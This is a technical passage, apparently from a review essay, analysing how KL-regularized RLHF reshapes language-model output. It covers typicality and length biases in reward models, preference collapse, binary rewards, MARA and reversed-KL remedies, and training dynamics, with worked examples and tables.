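Optimizing a reward of this form raises the reference model's probabilities to the power $\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$ and then tilts them by usefulness. Equally useful responses get the same tilt, so typicality bias favours the ones that are more probable under the reference model. Zhang and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in tasks such as creative writing, where many responses are about equally good.

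The coefficient $\alpha$ differs from the regression slope $b$, because $\alpha$ holds usefulness fixed and $b$ does not. For a single prompt,

$$b=\alpha+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(u,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)},$$

where $\ell$ is the base log-probability of the whole response. If useful responses also tend to be probable, $b$ is larger than $\alpha$. If the most useful responses are rare, $b$ is smaller and can be negative.

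In the running example, $\alpha$ and the slope $b$ can have opposite signs. If usefulness is $\ln 4$ for D and zero for A, B and C, and the typicality bias is $\alpha=0.2$, then $b$ is about −0.25. At $\beta=1$ the optimum is (0.420, 0.183, 0.080, 0.318), and its entropy is 1.241 nats, up from 1.213 under the reference model. But the odds of A against B, which are equally useful, rise from 2 to 2.3. Output becomes more varied overall but less varied among equally useful responses, so we can't tell from a positive $\alpha$ whether training will lower total entropy.

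### Per token or per response

The regression used the average log-probability per token, but the exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$ is correct only if $\alpha$ multiplies the log-probability of the whole response. The paper doesn't convert between the two, so the exponents that follow are calculations from its estimate, not results it reports.

Suppose every response has $L$ tokens. The average is then $\ell/L$, so the slope on the total is $\alpha/L$ and the exponent is

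$$\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta L}.$$

With $\alpha=0.57$, $\beta=0.1$ and 200 tokens, the exponent is about 1.03. Without the conversion it would be 6.7. The table gives the exponent for other lengths and for a weaker penalty.

| Response length (tokens) | Exponent at $\beta=0.1$ | Exponent at $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 58 |
| 20 | 1.29 | 3.85 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.006 | 1.06 |

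If one of two equally good responses starts out twice as probable as the other, an exponent of 6.7 makes it about 104 times as probable. An exponent of 1.03 leaves it about twice as probable.

The bias towards probable responses looks large in the rewards but is small compared with the base model's own log-probability gaps. In the matched pairs, a response that is more probable by one standard deviation, or 0.62 nats per token, gets 0.35 more reward. At $\beta=0.1$, that multiplies its odds against the other response by about 33. But over 200 tokens, 0.62 nats per token adds up to 124 nats, so the response is already $e^{124}$ times as probable as the other under the base model. The reward adds 3.5 nats to that gap, or about 3%.

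Even an exponent of 1.03 lowers entropy by about 12 nats if log-probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 nats. At 1 nat per token, a 200-token response would have an entropy of about 200 nats, so the loss is about 6%. That is far from the collapse onto the single most probable response that the paper derives for very large exponents.

The paper's explanation is more plausible for very short answers. For a request such as "Name a US state", many answers are only one or two tokens long, and the exponent could be large even at $\beta=0.1$. But this assumes that raters care as much about probability per token in a one-word answer as in the HelpSteer responses they rated, which the regression doesn't test.

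*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites the HelpSteer result in its review of earlier work. It notes that a perfectly estimated reward would still have the bias, and that more preference data would not remove it. Both points hold for any positive $\alpha$, but the size of the effect on diversity depends on the units of $\alpha$. For responses of a few hundred tokens, the effect looks modest unless $\beta$ is very small.

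### Length

The conversion assumes all responses have the same length. When lengths vary, long responses nearly always have low total log-probabilities, but their per-token averages are often high, because the first few tokens are the hardest to predict and a long text has many easier tokens after them. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they scored stories without the prompt. One story, which consisted only of the word "Silence", averaged −6.2 nats per token. They fixed the problem by putting the prompt in front of every story.

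The HelpSteer regression doesn't control for length. If raters prefer longer answers, and longer answers have higher average log-probabilities, then some of the estimated typicality bias is a preference for length.

With the total, a preference for length works in the opposite direction. Suppose that the reference model's responses to a prompt average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50, and that their log-probability per token averages −1 nat, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the two vary independently. Let the reward be $0.57$ times the per-token average plus $c$ times the length. Then

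$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r,\ell)=0.57\times200\times0.1^2-2500\,c=1.14-2500\,c.$$

This is zero at $c\approx0.00046$. A rater with that value of $c$ would choose a response that is 100 tokens longer 51% of the time, all else being equal. With any stronger preference for length, $\rho$ is negative even though the reward favours typical wording. The value of $c$ at which $\rho$ is zero depends heavily on how much the per-token average varies. The HelpSteer pairs imply a standard deviation of about 0.44 nats for single responses, and with that much variation the rater would have to choose the longer response 70% of the time for $\rho$ to be zero.

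Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how reward relates to length in five reward models. On RewardBench2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for an older model based on DeBERTa and 0.27 for one of the strongest recent models. These figures combine different prompts, so they may partly reflect prompts that call for long answers and also tend to get high rewards. To compare responses to the same prompt, they scored 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts. The absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged only 0.10 across the five models. Since $\rho$ is also defined within a prompt, 0.10 is the more relevant figure.

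The direction of the length effect varied between models too. Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to maths problems from about 171 words to 477 and compared them with wrong answers of ordinary length. The older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer ones chose it less often. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

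Reward models can also learn preferences that people don't have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs. An estimate of $\alpha$ from human ratings may therefore be wrong for a reward model trained on such ratings.

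Controlling for length in the regression would help to isolate a preference for typical wording, but the result would no longer be the $b$ that predicts the entropy of whole responses, because that prediction needs the total effect, including any effect of length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the coefficients in such a regression depend on the responses used to estimate them as well as on the reward. A slope estimated from HelpSteer pairs may not hold for a particular reference model's responses, before or after training.

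A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a reward that included a length penalty, learned to give shorter responses, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Neither problem appeared in training without the penalty. Correcting a reward for one feature can shift the training pressure onto a correlated feature, and log-probability is correlated with many features of a text.

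### Familiar styles

A reward model may also favour text that sounds like a particular language model. Fein and colleagues tested this with ten language models and 4,800 responses to real users' prompts. For each language model, they calculated how much more probable a response was, per byte of text, under that model than it typically was under the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation's absolute value averaged between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model. For some language models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative.

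These correlations aren't estimates of $\rho$. By comparing each language model with the others, the researchers removed most of the effect of text that every model finds probable, and typicality bias is supposed to be a preference for exactly that text. To see the consequence for training, suppose that the reward includes $c\,[\log p(y)-\log m(y)]$, where $m$ stands for the probability that other models give the response. This part of the reward alone would lead to

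$$\pi^*(y)\propto p(y)^{1+c/\beta}\,m(y)^{-c/\beta}.$$

For positive $c$, training would favour text that is characteristic of the reference model, whereas a lower temperature favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability, whether or not it is characteristic. If the reward model gives higher scores to the style of another language model, training would move the output towards that style instead.

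Reward models usually start out as language models, so they could inherit a preference for text from related models. Fein and colleagues cite work by Malik and colleagues in which reward models ranked text from models derived from the same base model slightly higher on average. RLHF also worked better when the reward model and the model being trained had the same base. Such a preference could raise $\rho$ when the reference model belongs to the same family, although the reported effect on rankings is small.

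### Judges before and after training

AI judges compare responses in place of human raters, and their choices can also serve as training data. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which AI judges scored predictable text higher than people did. They asked whether post-training creates or strengthens this preference, using two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training.

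Each checkpoint judged 200 pairs of very short stories written by models from the other family. The researchers recorded the probability the checkpoint gave each story when asked which was better. They regressed this on the difference in per-token log-probability, with length held fixed. The table shows how much the probability of choosing a story changes for each extra nat per token, so a positive number means a preference for predictable stories.

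| Training stage of the judge | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | +0.057 | −0.024 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.048 | −0.023 |
| DPO | +0.064 | −0.076 |
| After further reinforcement learning | +0.069 | no such stage |

Training hardly changed the OLMo-2 judges' preference for predictable stories, and if it changed the Zephyr judges' preference at all, it weakened it. The study's upper bound on any increase is 2.7 percentage points for an average pair of stories and about 5 for the pairs with the widest gaps. The same training made the models' own stories more predictable, so training can narrow a model's writing without a similar change in its judgements.

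The OLMo-2 preference was already there in the pretrained model, and this is the only number in the table whose 95% interval excludes zero. For choices near 50%, multiplying a slope by 4 converts it roughly to the log-odds scale of $\alpha$. On that scale, the slopes in the table range from about −0.30 to +0.28, compared with 0.57 and 0.65 from HelpSteer. The tasks and raters were different, so the two sets of numbers don't contradict each other, but they suggest that typicality bias varies in strength between settings.

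The sign of these slopes is hard to interpret because the two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, and models from later stages wrote more predictable stories. This makes a preference for predictable stories difficult to separate from a preference for the output of later stages. When the researchers controlled for stage, the slopes for the trained OLMo-2 judges were close to zero. The study also used only ten story prompts. It is better evidence that training didn't add a large preference for predictability than it is about whether the judges prefer predictable stories.

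In one test, the judges' choices depended more on the question than on their training stage. Every judge reliably chose a story over the same words in random order when asked which text was better, but none of the trained judges did so when asked which was more creative. Zephyr's supervised fine-tuned model chose the scrambled version as more creative 87% of the time. Scrambled text has an extremely low log-probability, so a reward based on that judge's creativity judgments could have a strongly negative $\rho$ if the reference model sometimes produced nonsense.

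### Samples from a trained model

Tan and colleagues measured the two relevant quantities, the reward model's score and the log-probability of the whole response under the reference model, but on responses from a model that had already trained on that reward. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after RLHF, under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across the 50,000 individual responses, the rank correlation between reward and log-probability was +0.38. When they resampled the responses into large collections, the correlation between the collections' average reward and average log-probability was −0.93.

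This reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which the relationship within groups differs from the relationship between them. Suppose one sampler produces three texts with log-probabilities of −60, −50 and −40 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A second sampler produces texts with log-probabilities of −80, −70 and −60 and rewards of 2, 3 and 4. More probable texts have higher rewards within each group, and the correlation over all six texts is slightly positive. But the second group has a higher average reward than the first (3 compared with 2), even though its average log-probability is lower (−70 compared with −50).

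Tan and colleagues explain the negative correlation by their theorem that average log-probability and average reward trade off in large samples from the optimum. This can't be the whole explanation, because the averages of collections drawn independently from a single distribution have the same correlation as single responses do. Averaging divides the covariance and both variances by the same number. The correlation of −0.93 must therefore come from differences between the 25 sampler settings. Each collection contained 200,000 resampled texts, so collections from the same setting were almost identical, and the 50,000 data points amount to roughly 25. Higher temperatures produced less probable text with a higher average reward, but this result describes sampling from one trained model and is weak evidence of whether its reward is higher for probable responses.

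The +0.38 correlation for single responses is closer to what we want, but it pools responses from 1,000 prompts. Some prompts may have both more probable responses and higher rewards than others, which would create a correlation even if reward did not depend on log-probability within each prompt.

The other problem is the training itself. Improbable responses are common in a sample from the optimum only if they have high rewards, and this can completely change the correlation between reward and log-probability. Take the earlier example of three responses with probabilities 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 and rewards 1, 0 and 2. Under the reference model, the correlation is +0.91. At $\beta=0.147$, the first and third responses each have about half the probability, and the correlation is almost −1. But if rewards and log-probabilities follow a joint normal distribution, tilting doesn't change the correlation.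 We can't tell how far the +0.38 is from the value under the reference model without knowing the shape of the distribution.

### What is known of $b$ and $\rho$

The agreement rates in *Verbalized Sampling* allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. If the gaps in reward and in log-probability between two responses follow a joint bell curve, the chance that they have the same sign is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

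Agreement of 51.6% corresponds to a correlation of 0.05, and 61.7% to 0.36. Random errors by raters push agreement towards 50%, so the correlation with the reward behind their choices could be somewhat higher. The paper describes the check only as a comparison of probabilities and doesn't specify whether they were averaged per token. The pairs also aren't samples from a reference model. For recent reward models, the correlation of 0.10 between reward and length within a prompt suggests that length alone would move $\rho$ by at most about 0.1 in either direction.

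A modest positive $\rho$ fits most of this evidence, but $\rho$ could be zero or slightly negative for a particular reward model. Even with a correlation of 0.36, a linear function of log-probability explains only 13% of the variance in reward. Learned rewards therefore appear to be far from the special case in which tilting is the same as lowering the temperature.

The slope is even less certain. The HelpSteer estimate gives about 0.003 per nat for responses that all have 200 tokens. In the example with varying lengths, the slope falls to 0.0004 even without a preference for length, because most of the variation in total log-probability comes from length. A slight preference for longer responses makes the slope negative.

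A single slope may also be a poor description of how reward varies with log-probability. Tan and colleagues review studies in which text quality rises with probability until near the typical log-probability of human writing, then falls. If a reward has this shape, $b$ could be positive for a reference model that often produces improbable text and negative for one whose output is already very predictable.

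The uncertainty about $\rho$ matters because $\rho$ determines what causes most of the entropy loss. In the bell-curve formula, the correlation causes a loss of $\rho\sqrt{2D\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)}$, and any tilt with a KL divergence of $D$ loses a further $D$ nats. If log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 nats and $\rho$ is 0.05, the second loss is larger once $D$ exceeds 2 nats. If $\rho$ is 0.36, the loss from the correlation is larger until $D$ reaches about 104 nats. The existing estimates are consistent with both cases. Scoring a few dozen reference-model responses to each of many prompts would narrow the range, and it would not require training a model.

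## Reward gaps, ties and the strength of the KL penalty

A reward can remove most of a model's variety without favouring probable text. Suppose the reference model has four responses, A to D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The reward is $\ln 4$ for A and C and zero for B and D, so raters prefer either A or C to either B or D 80% of the time. The correlation between this reward and base log-probability is zero. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is nevertheless almost exactly (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0), and entropy falls from 1.19 to 0.50 nats. The average base log-probability doesn't change, so the fall in entropy equals the KL divergence from the reference model.

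Lowering the temperature of the same model moves its distribution towards (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). This reduces the probability of C and D because they are rare, whereas reward tilting reduces the probability of B and D because raters like them less.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The size of the effect follows from two formulas we already have. Let $q$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Putting this gap into the formula for the odds between two responses gives

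$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Slocum and colleagues state the same result as $\pi^*(y)\propto p(y)\,q^{1/\beta}$, where $q$ is the share that prefers $y$. With an 80/20 split and $\beta=0.1$, the preference odds of 4 become $4^{10}$, about a million to one. The table shows the majority response's probability when both responses are equally likely under the reference model.

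| Share of raters who prefer it | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With more than two options, the same thing happens to each pair. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. If the reward reproduces these shares and the reference model gives all four policies equal probability, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ gives the leading policy a probability of 99.996%.

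These figures assume even base odds. At $\beta=0.1$, an 80/20 preference adds 13.9 nats to the log-odds, but two specific 200-token responses can easily differ by more than that in log-probability under the reference model. The amplification therefore matters most for one-word answers and for choices between ideas, where the base odds are modest. If every text that expresses one idea has a reward $\ln 4$ higher than every text that expresses another, tilting multiplies the odds between the ideas by about a million.

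*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, under a definition that counts a model as collapsed only if some options have zero probability. The optimum keeps every option possible, but if the odds against the minority response are a million to one, a user would need about 700,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it once.

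### What a value of β means

Slocum and colleagues' range of 0.01 to 0.1 comes from RLHF and DPO on text. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a method for training image models, uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$.

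These numbers can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. Raters' choices set the scale of a Bradley–Terry reward, but the designer of a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer could equally have chosen 10. If a developer divides a Bradley–Terry reward by 5 before training, an 80/20 preference at $\beta=0.1$ yields odds of $4^2=16$ instead of about a million.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

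In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "preference collapse" when a trained model almost completely ignores minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, because the objective itself causes it.

Part of the fault is the exponent $1/\beta$, but setting $\beta=1$ doesn't fix everything. If raters split 80/20 in favour of a response to which the reference model gives only 10%, the optimum has odds of $4\times\frac19$ and gives that response 31%. Xiao and colleagues therefore look for a penalty whose optimum reproduces the reward model's own preference distribution,

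$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}.$$

They replace the KL penalty with an unknown bonus $R(\pi(y))$ that depends on the response's current probability, and solve for $R$. At the maximum of $\sum_y\pi(y)\,[r(y)+R(\pi(y))]$, the quantity $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. The target requires $r=\log\pi$ plus a constant, so

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\log\pi+\text{constant},\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

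The two constants don't affect the optimum, because they contribute the same average amount for every policy. The remaining term is $-\log\pi$, whose average is the entropy. Preference matching thus means maximizing reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. Unlike the KL penalty at $\beta=1$, it has no term favouring text with a high probability under the reference model.

That term is essential for whole texts. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with the matching objective, the model stopped producing readable sentences. Its perplexity on test samples, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the matching objective and 5.48 after ordinary RLHF.

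The suspected cause is the number of possible texts. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. Even if $10^{18}$ of those were sensible replies with equal rewards, nonsense would get most of the probability unless its reward were about 175 lower, and reward models aren't trained to make distinctions that large.

The proposed fix separates sensible from meaningless responses and multiplies the weight of each meaningless one by a tiny number $\epsilon$. The optimum then matches preferences among the sensible responses. In effect, this restores the KL penalty at $\beta=1$, but with a reference distribution that gives all sensible responses equal probability.

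With this version, the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preference distribution was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, down from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF. For OPT-1.3B, it was 0.68, down from 1.16. Some improvement is to be expected, because the method optimizes something close to this measure, and both models are still far from matching the preference distribution.

### When disagreement is noise

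Matching raters' preferences is a good goal only if their disagreements reflect real differences in preference. Slocum and colleagues trained on the HH-RLHF dataset, and they note that its raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If so, raising preferences to a high power works like a majority vote and removes the noise.

Suppose one response in each pair is better and every rater picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. That probability must be about 75% for two raters to agree 63% of the time. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response, a preference-matching model would give the worse one a quarter of the time. The optimum at $\beta=0.1$ would give it about once in 77,000 responses.

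The dissenting quarter may instead be people with different tastes, which the reward model can't tell from noise. In that case, the same calculation implies that the tuned model almost never gives the answers they prefer. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues, who control the entropy separately, got their best results with less sharpening than ordinary DPO but more than exact matching.

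Sharpening can also hurt when there is a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, though 60% of preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates. If these shares are treated as preference odds and the base model uses the two methods equally often, the tuned model tries coordinates 1.7% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. The probability that at least one of ten attempts uses coordinates is then only 16%. It would be 99.4% if the model used coordinates 40% of the time.

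### Ties and rewards of 0 or 1

Responses with equal rewards keep their base odds at every $\beta$. Slocum and colleagues also argue that if a writer is indifferent between two synonyms, the RLHF optimum will nearly always produce the same one, but this isn't true when the indifference is exact.

The argument is stronger for learned rewards, which almost never tie exactly. If the KL penalty is weak enough, small errors in the reward model make the policy strongly favor one synonym over another. For example, if those errors separate the synonyms' rewards by 0.1, the odds between them change by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

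Exact ties are the norm when a program checks the answer and pays 1 or 0. Let $A$ be the reference model's accuracy, meaning the total probability of its correct responses. Tilting multiplies each correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the wrong ones alone before normalizing, so the optimum's accuracy is

$$\mu=\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-A)+A\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

If a reference model gives two wrong answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and two correct ones 0.15 and 0.05, it is right 20% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,026, and accuracy rises to 99.98%. The correct answers now have probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as before. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero and the optimum becomes the reference model conditioned on being correct. Dymetman (2026) calls this the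 filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Of all distributions that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence is $-\ln A$, where $A$ is the reference model's accuracy, or 1.61 nats here.

By contrast, lowering the whole-response temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of this model's most common wrong answer to 0.68 and reduces its accuracy to 7%.

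Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy instead of $\beta$. Reaching 90% requires $\beta=0.23$ for a model that starts at 10%, 0.45 for one that starts at 50%, and no training for one that starts at 90%. Our model starts at 20% and requires 0.28. The usual values of $\beta$ are lower than that, so they already put the optimum close to the filtered model.

### Collapse in the target distribution

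GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity is lost because the optimal distribution is itself often concentrated on one kind of answer, whereas researchers often blame poor exploration or an optimizer that gets stuck. The ICLR 2026 version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, adds that this holds regardless of the training algorithm.

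They reach this conclusion from the odds formula, since a small $\beta$ amplifies unequal rewards and ties leave rare correct answers rare. The formula also gives the $\beta$ at which a common answer and a better-rewarded rare one are equally likely:

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log p(y_1)-\log p(y_2)}.$$

In one simulation, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05, while the rare answer has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The rare answer should therefore become the more probable one when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13. In the trained policy, the common answer was more probable at $\beta=0.15$ and the rare one at $\beta=0.10$.

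The phrase "designed to mode collapse" describes unequal rewards better than ties. With a 0/1 reward, the optimal policy is as varied among correct answers as the reference model. If one correct answer dominates the others at the optimum, it already dominated them in the reference model.

#### Reversing the KL divergence

A common suggestion is to put the reference model first in the KL penalty, on the theory that this order makes the trained model cover everything the reference model can do. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the usual order for making models neglect parts of the target, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also treats the divergence as a key to preserving diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual order drops parts of a target only when the model is too inflexible to match it. With a flexible model, the order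 changes the target itself. The optimum for the reversed penalty is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,p(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Ties again keep their base odds, and a small $\beta$ again concentrates the distribution on the highest reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the order of the arguments in the KL penalty matters less than $\beta$ and the relative sizes of rewards and base probabilities. But the formula suggests that the order can matter a great deal at a fixed $\beta$. For an 80/20 preference with even base odds and $\beta=0.1$, the minority response has a probability of 3.5% under the reversed penalty and one in a million under the usual penalty. At $\beta=0.01$, the reversed penalty leaves it with about 0.4%, because the minority share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially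 in $1/\beta$. The reversed penalty also lowers accuracy, which in the 0/1 example at $\beta=0.1$ is 92% instead of 99.98%.

#### A different reward for good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. It picks a threshold for "good" and takes the most probable response above it, $z$, as an anchor. Every response above the threshold then gets the reward

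$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log p(z)-\log p(y)\big].$$

Among good responses, the new reward $\bar r(y)$ equals $-\beta$ times the base log-probability plus a constant. Multiplying $p(y)$ by $e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$ therefore gives the same value, $p(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, for all of them. This is the special case with an exponent of zero, or an infinite temperature. Other responses keep their ordinary reward. In the 20% example, the rarer correct answer needs a bonus of only 0.11 to become as likely as the more common one.

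The equality is between texts, so an idea with many good wordings would get more probability than an idea with few. In practice, training uses only texts that the current model produces, which limits this effect.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a small task in which Qwen2.5-3B had to output a random 1 or 2 and received a reward of 1 for either. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers, whatever the $\beta$. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

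They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward. GRPO and RLOO are standard training algorithms. The last column gives the number of functionally different answers in a set of samples, with standard errors of about 0.25.

| Training | Reward from a second reward model | Variety of meaning (embeddings) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
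| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL order | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL order | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct answers here, so MARA had little lost variety to restore. Only the version with the reversed penalty gave considerably more distinct answers, and neither version's answers varied more in meaning than those from ordinary training. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than the existing method, but they were no more varied in overall structure.

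### Collapse on the way to the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues' theory does not fully explain the results of the task with 1 and 2. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the optimum should keep the odds between them the same as in the original model. Most runs collapsed onto 1, which the original model preferred, but some collapsed onto 2, and no target of this form explains that. Something in training must have broken the tie.

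Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. They consider a model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome and follow exact gradient ascent on expected reward, without sampling noise. The log-odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_i a_i-\pi_j a_j,$$

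where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average. Each outcome's update is proportional to its own probability. If two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger push, which makes it more common still.

We can solve these equations exactly for the model that starts at 20% accuracy. The odds between the two correct answers start at 3 and rise to 6 at 50% accuracy, 23 at 90% and about 112 at 99%. They grow without limit, but more and more slowly, because the training updates shrink as wrong answers become less likely.

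Sinha and colleagues claim that the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return, but it does not hold for the penalized objective. The penalty pulls tied outcomes back towards their base odds, and if every outcome keeps some probability, training can settle only at the tilted optimum. This pull is, however, proportional to $\beta$ and, for a rare outcome, to its probability, so recovery can take far longer than anyone trains. The two accounts are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum, while Sinha and colleagues describe the training dynamics. Without a KL penalty, only the training dynamics can explain what happens to ties.

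Dymetman's experiments with a toy model support this reading. The model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a text is correct if its last token matches its first. He used exact gradients and kept the KL penalty. Even a model that could represent the filtered distribution perfectly collapsed when $\beta$ was small.

He also tested a model that is given only the previous token when it writes the next one. It can't use the first token when it writes the third, so the easiest way for it to produce a correct text is to repeat one token three times. At $\beta=0.2$, three such texts together had 97% of the probability, and at $\beta=0.1$ a single text had 97%. The filtered model would spread its probability over nine texts. A modern language model can use the whole preceding text, so it would not fail this way, but Dymetman cites proofs that models that write one token at a time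 cannot produce some filtered distributions. In those cases, the order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters for the reason Kruszewski and colleagues give.

To remedy this, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which they estimate from its frequency in a group of samples. The probabilities then converge to values proportional to the rewards, so tied outcomes become equally likely and an outcome worth 0.9 is nearly as common as one worth 1. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where the goal is to find as many valid solutions to a puzzle as possible. Replacing GRPO with their method raised the share of valid solutions found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional shapes and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. To use it, someone must decide when two samples count as the same outcome, which is easy for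 graphs but hard for essays.

### Telling these patterns from a lower temperature

The model with 20% accuracy shows how the mechanisms differ. The rows with a KL penalty use $\beta=0.1$.

| Distribution | Wrong 1 | Wrong 2 | Right 1 | Right 2 | Odds, Right 1 to Right 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 9 |
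| Optimum, 0/1 reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 3 |
| Optimum, MARA reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| No penalty, stopped at 99% accuracy | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.981 | 0.009 | 112 |

Temperature scaling preserves the reference model's ranking of answers and raises the odds between every pair to the same power. The optimum for a 0/1 reward ranks all the correct answers above all the wrong ones but keeps the reference model's odds within each group. MARA removes the ranking among correct answers.

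Training without a KL penalty is the easiest case to mistake for a lower temperature, because the likelier of two correct answers becomes even more likely relative to the other. In this example, the odds between the two correct answers grow as much as they would if the temperature fell to 0.23. But the odds between the two wrong answers shrink from 1.67 to 1.06, as they would if the temperature rose.

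A researcher could therefore compare the odds between equally rewarded answers before and after training. Unchanged odds would be consistent with the exact optimum, while a shift towards the likelier answer would suggest an effect of the path that optimization took. With a learned reward, typicality bias could also break the tie in favour of the likelier answer.

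## How trained models compare with the predicted optimum

Comparing the odds between equally rewarded answers can test for a temperature change when the answers are short enough to recur. A chat model almost never produces the same 200-token response twice, so testing it requires averaging over many samples.

### Fitting a temperature to a trained model

Let $\pi$ be the trained model, $p$ the model it started from, and $\ell(y)=\log p(y)$. Sample responses from $\pi$, average their $\ell$, and find the exponent $\gamma$ at which the tempered model has the same average:

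$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\gamma}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell].$$

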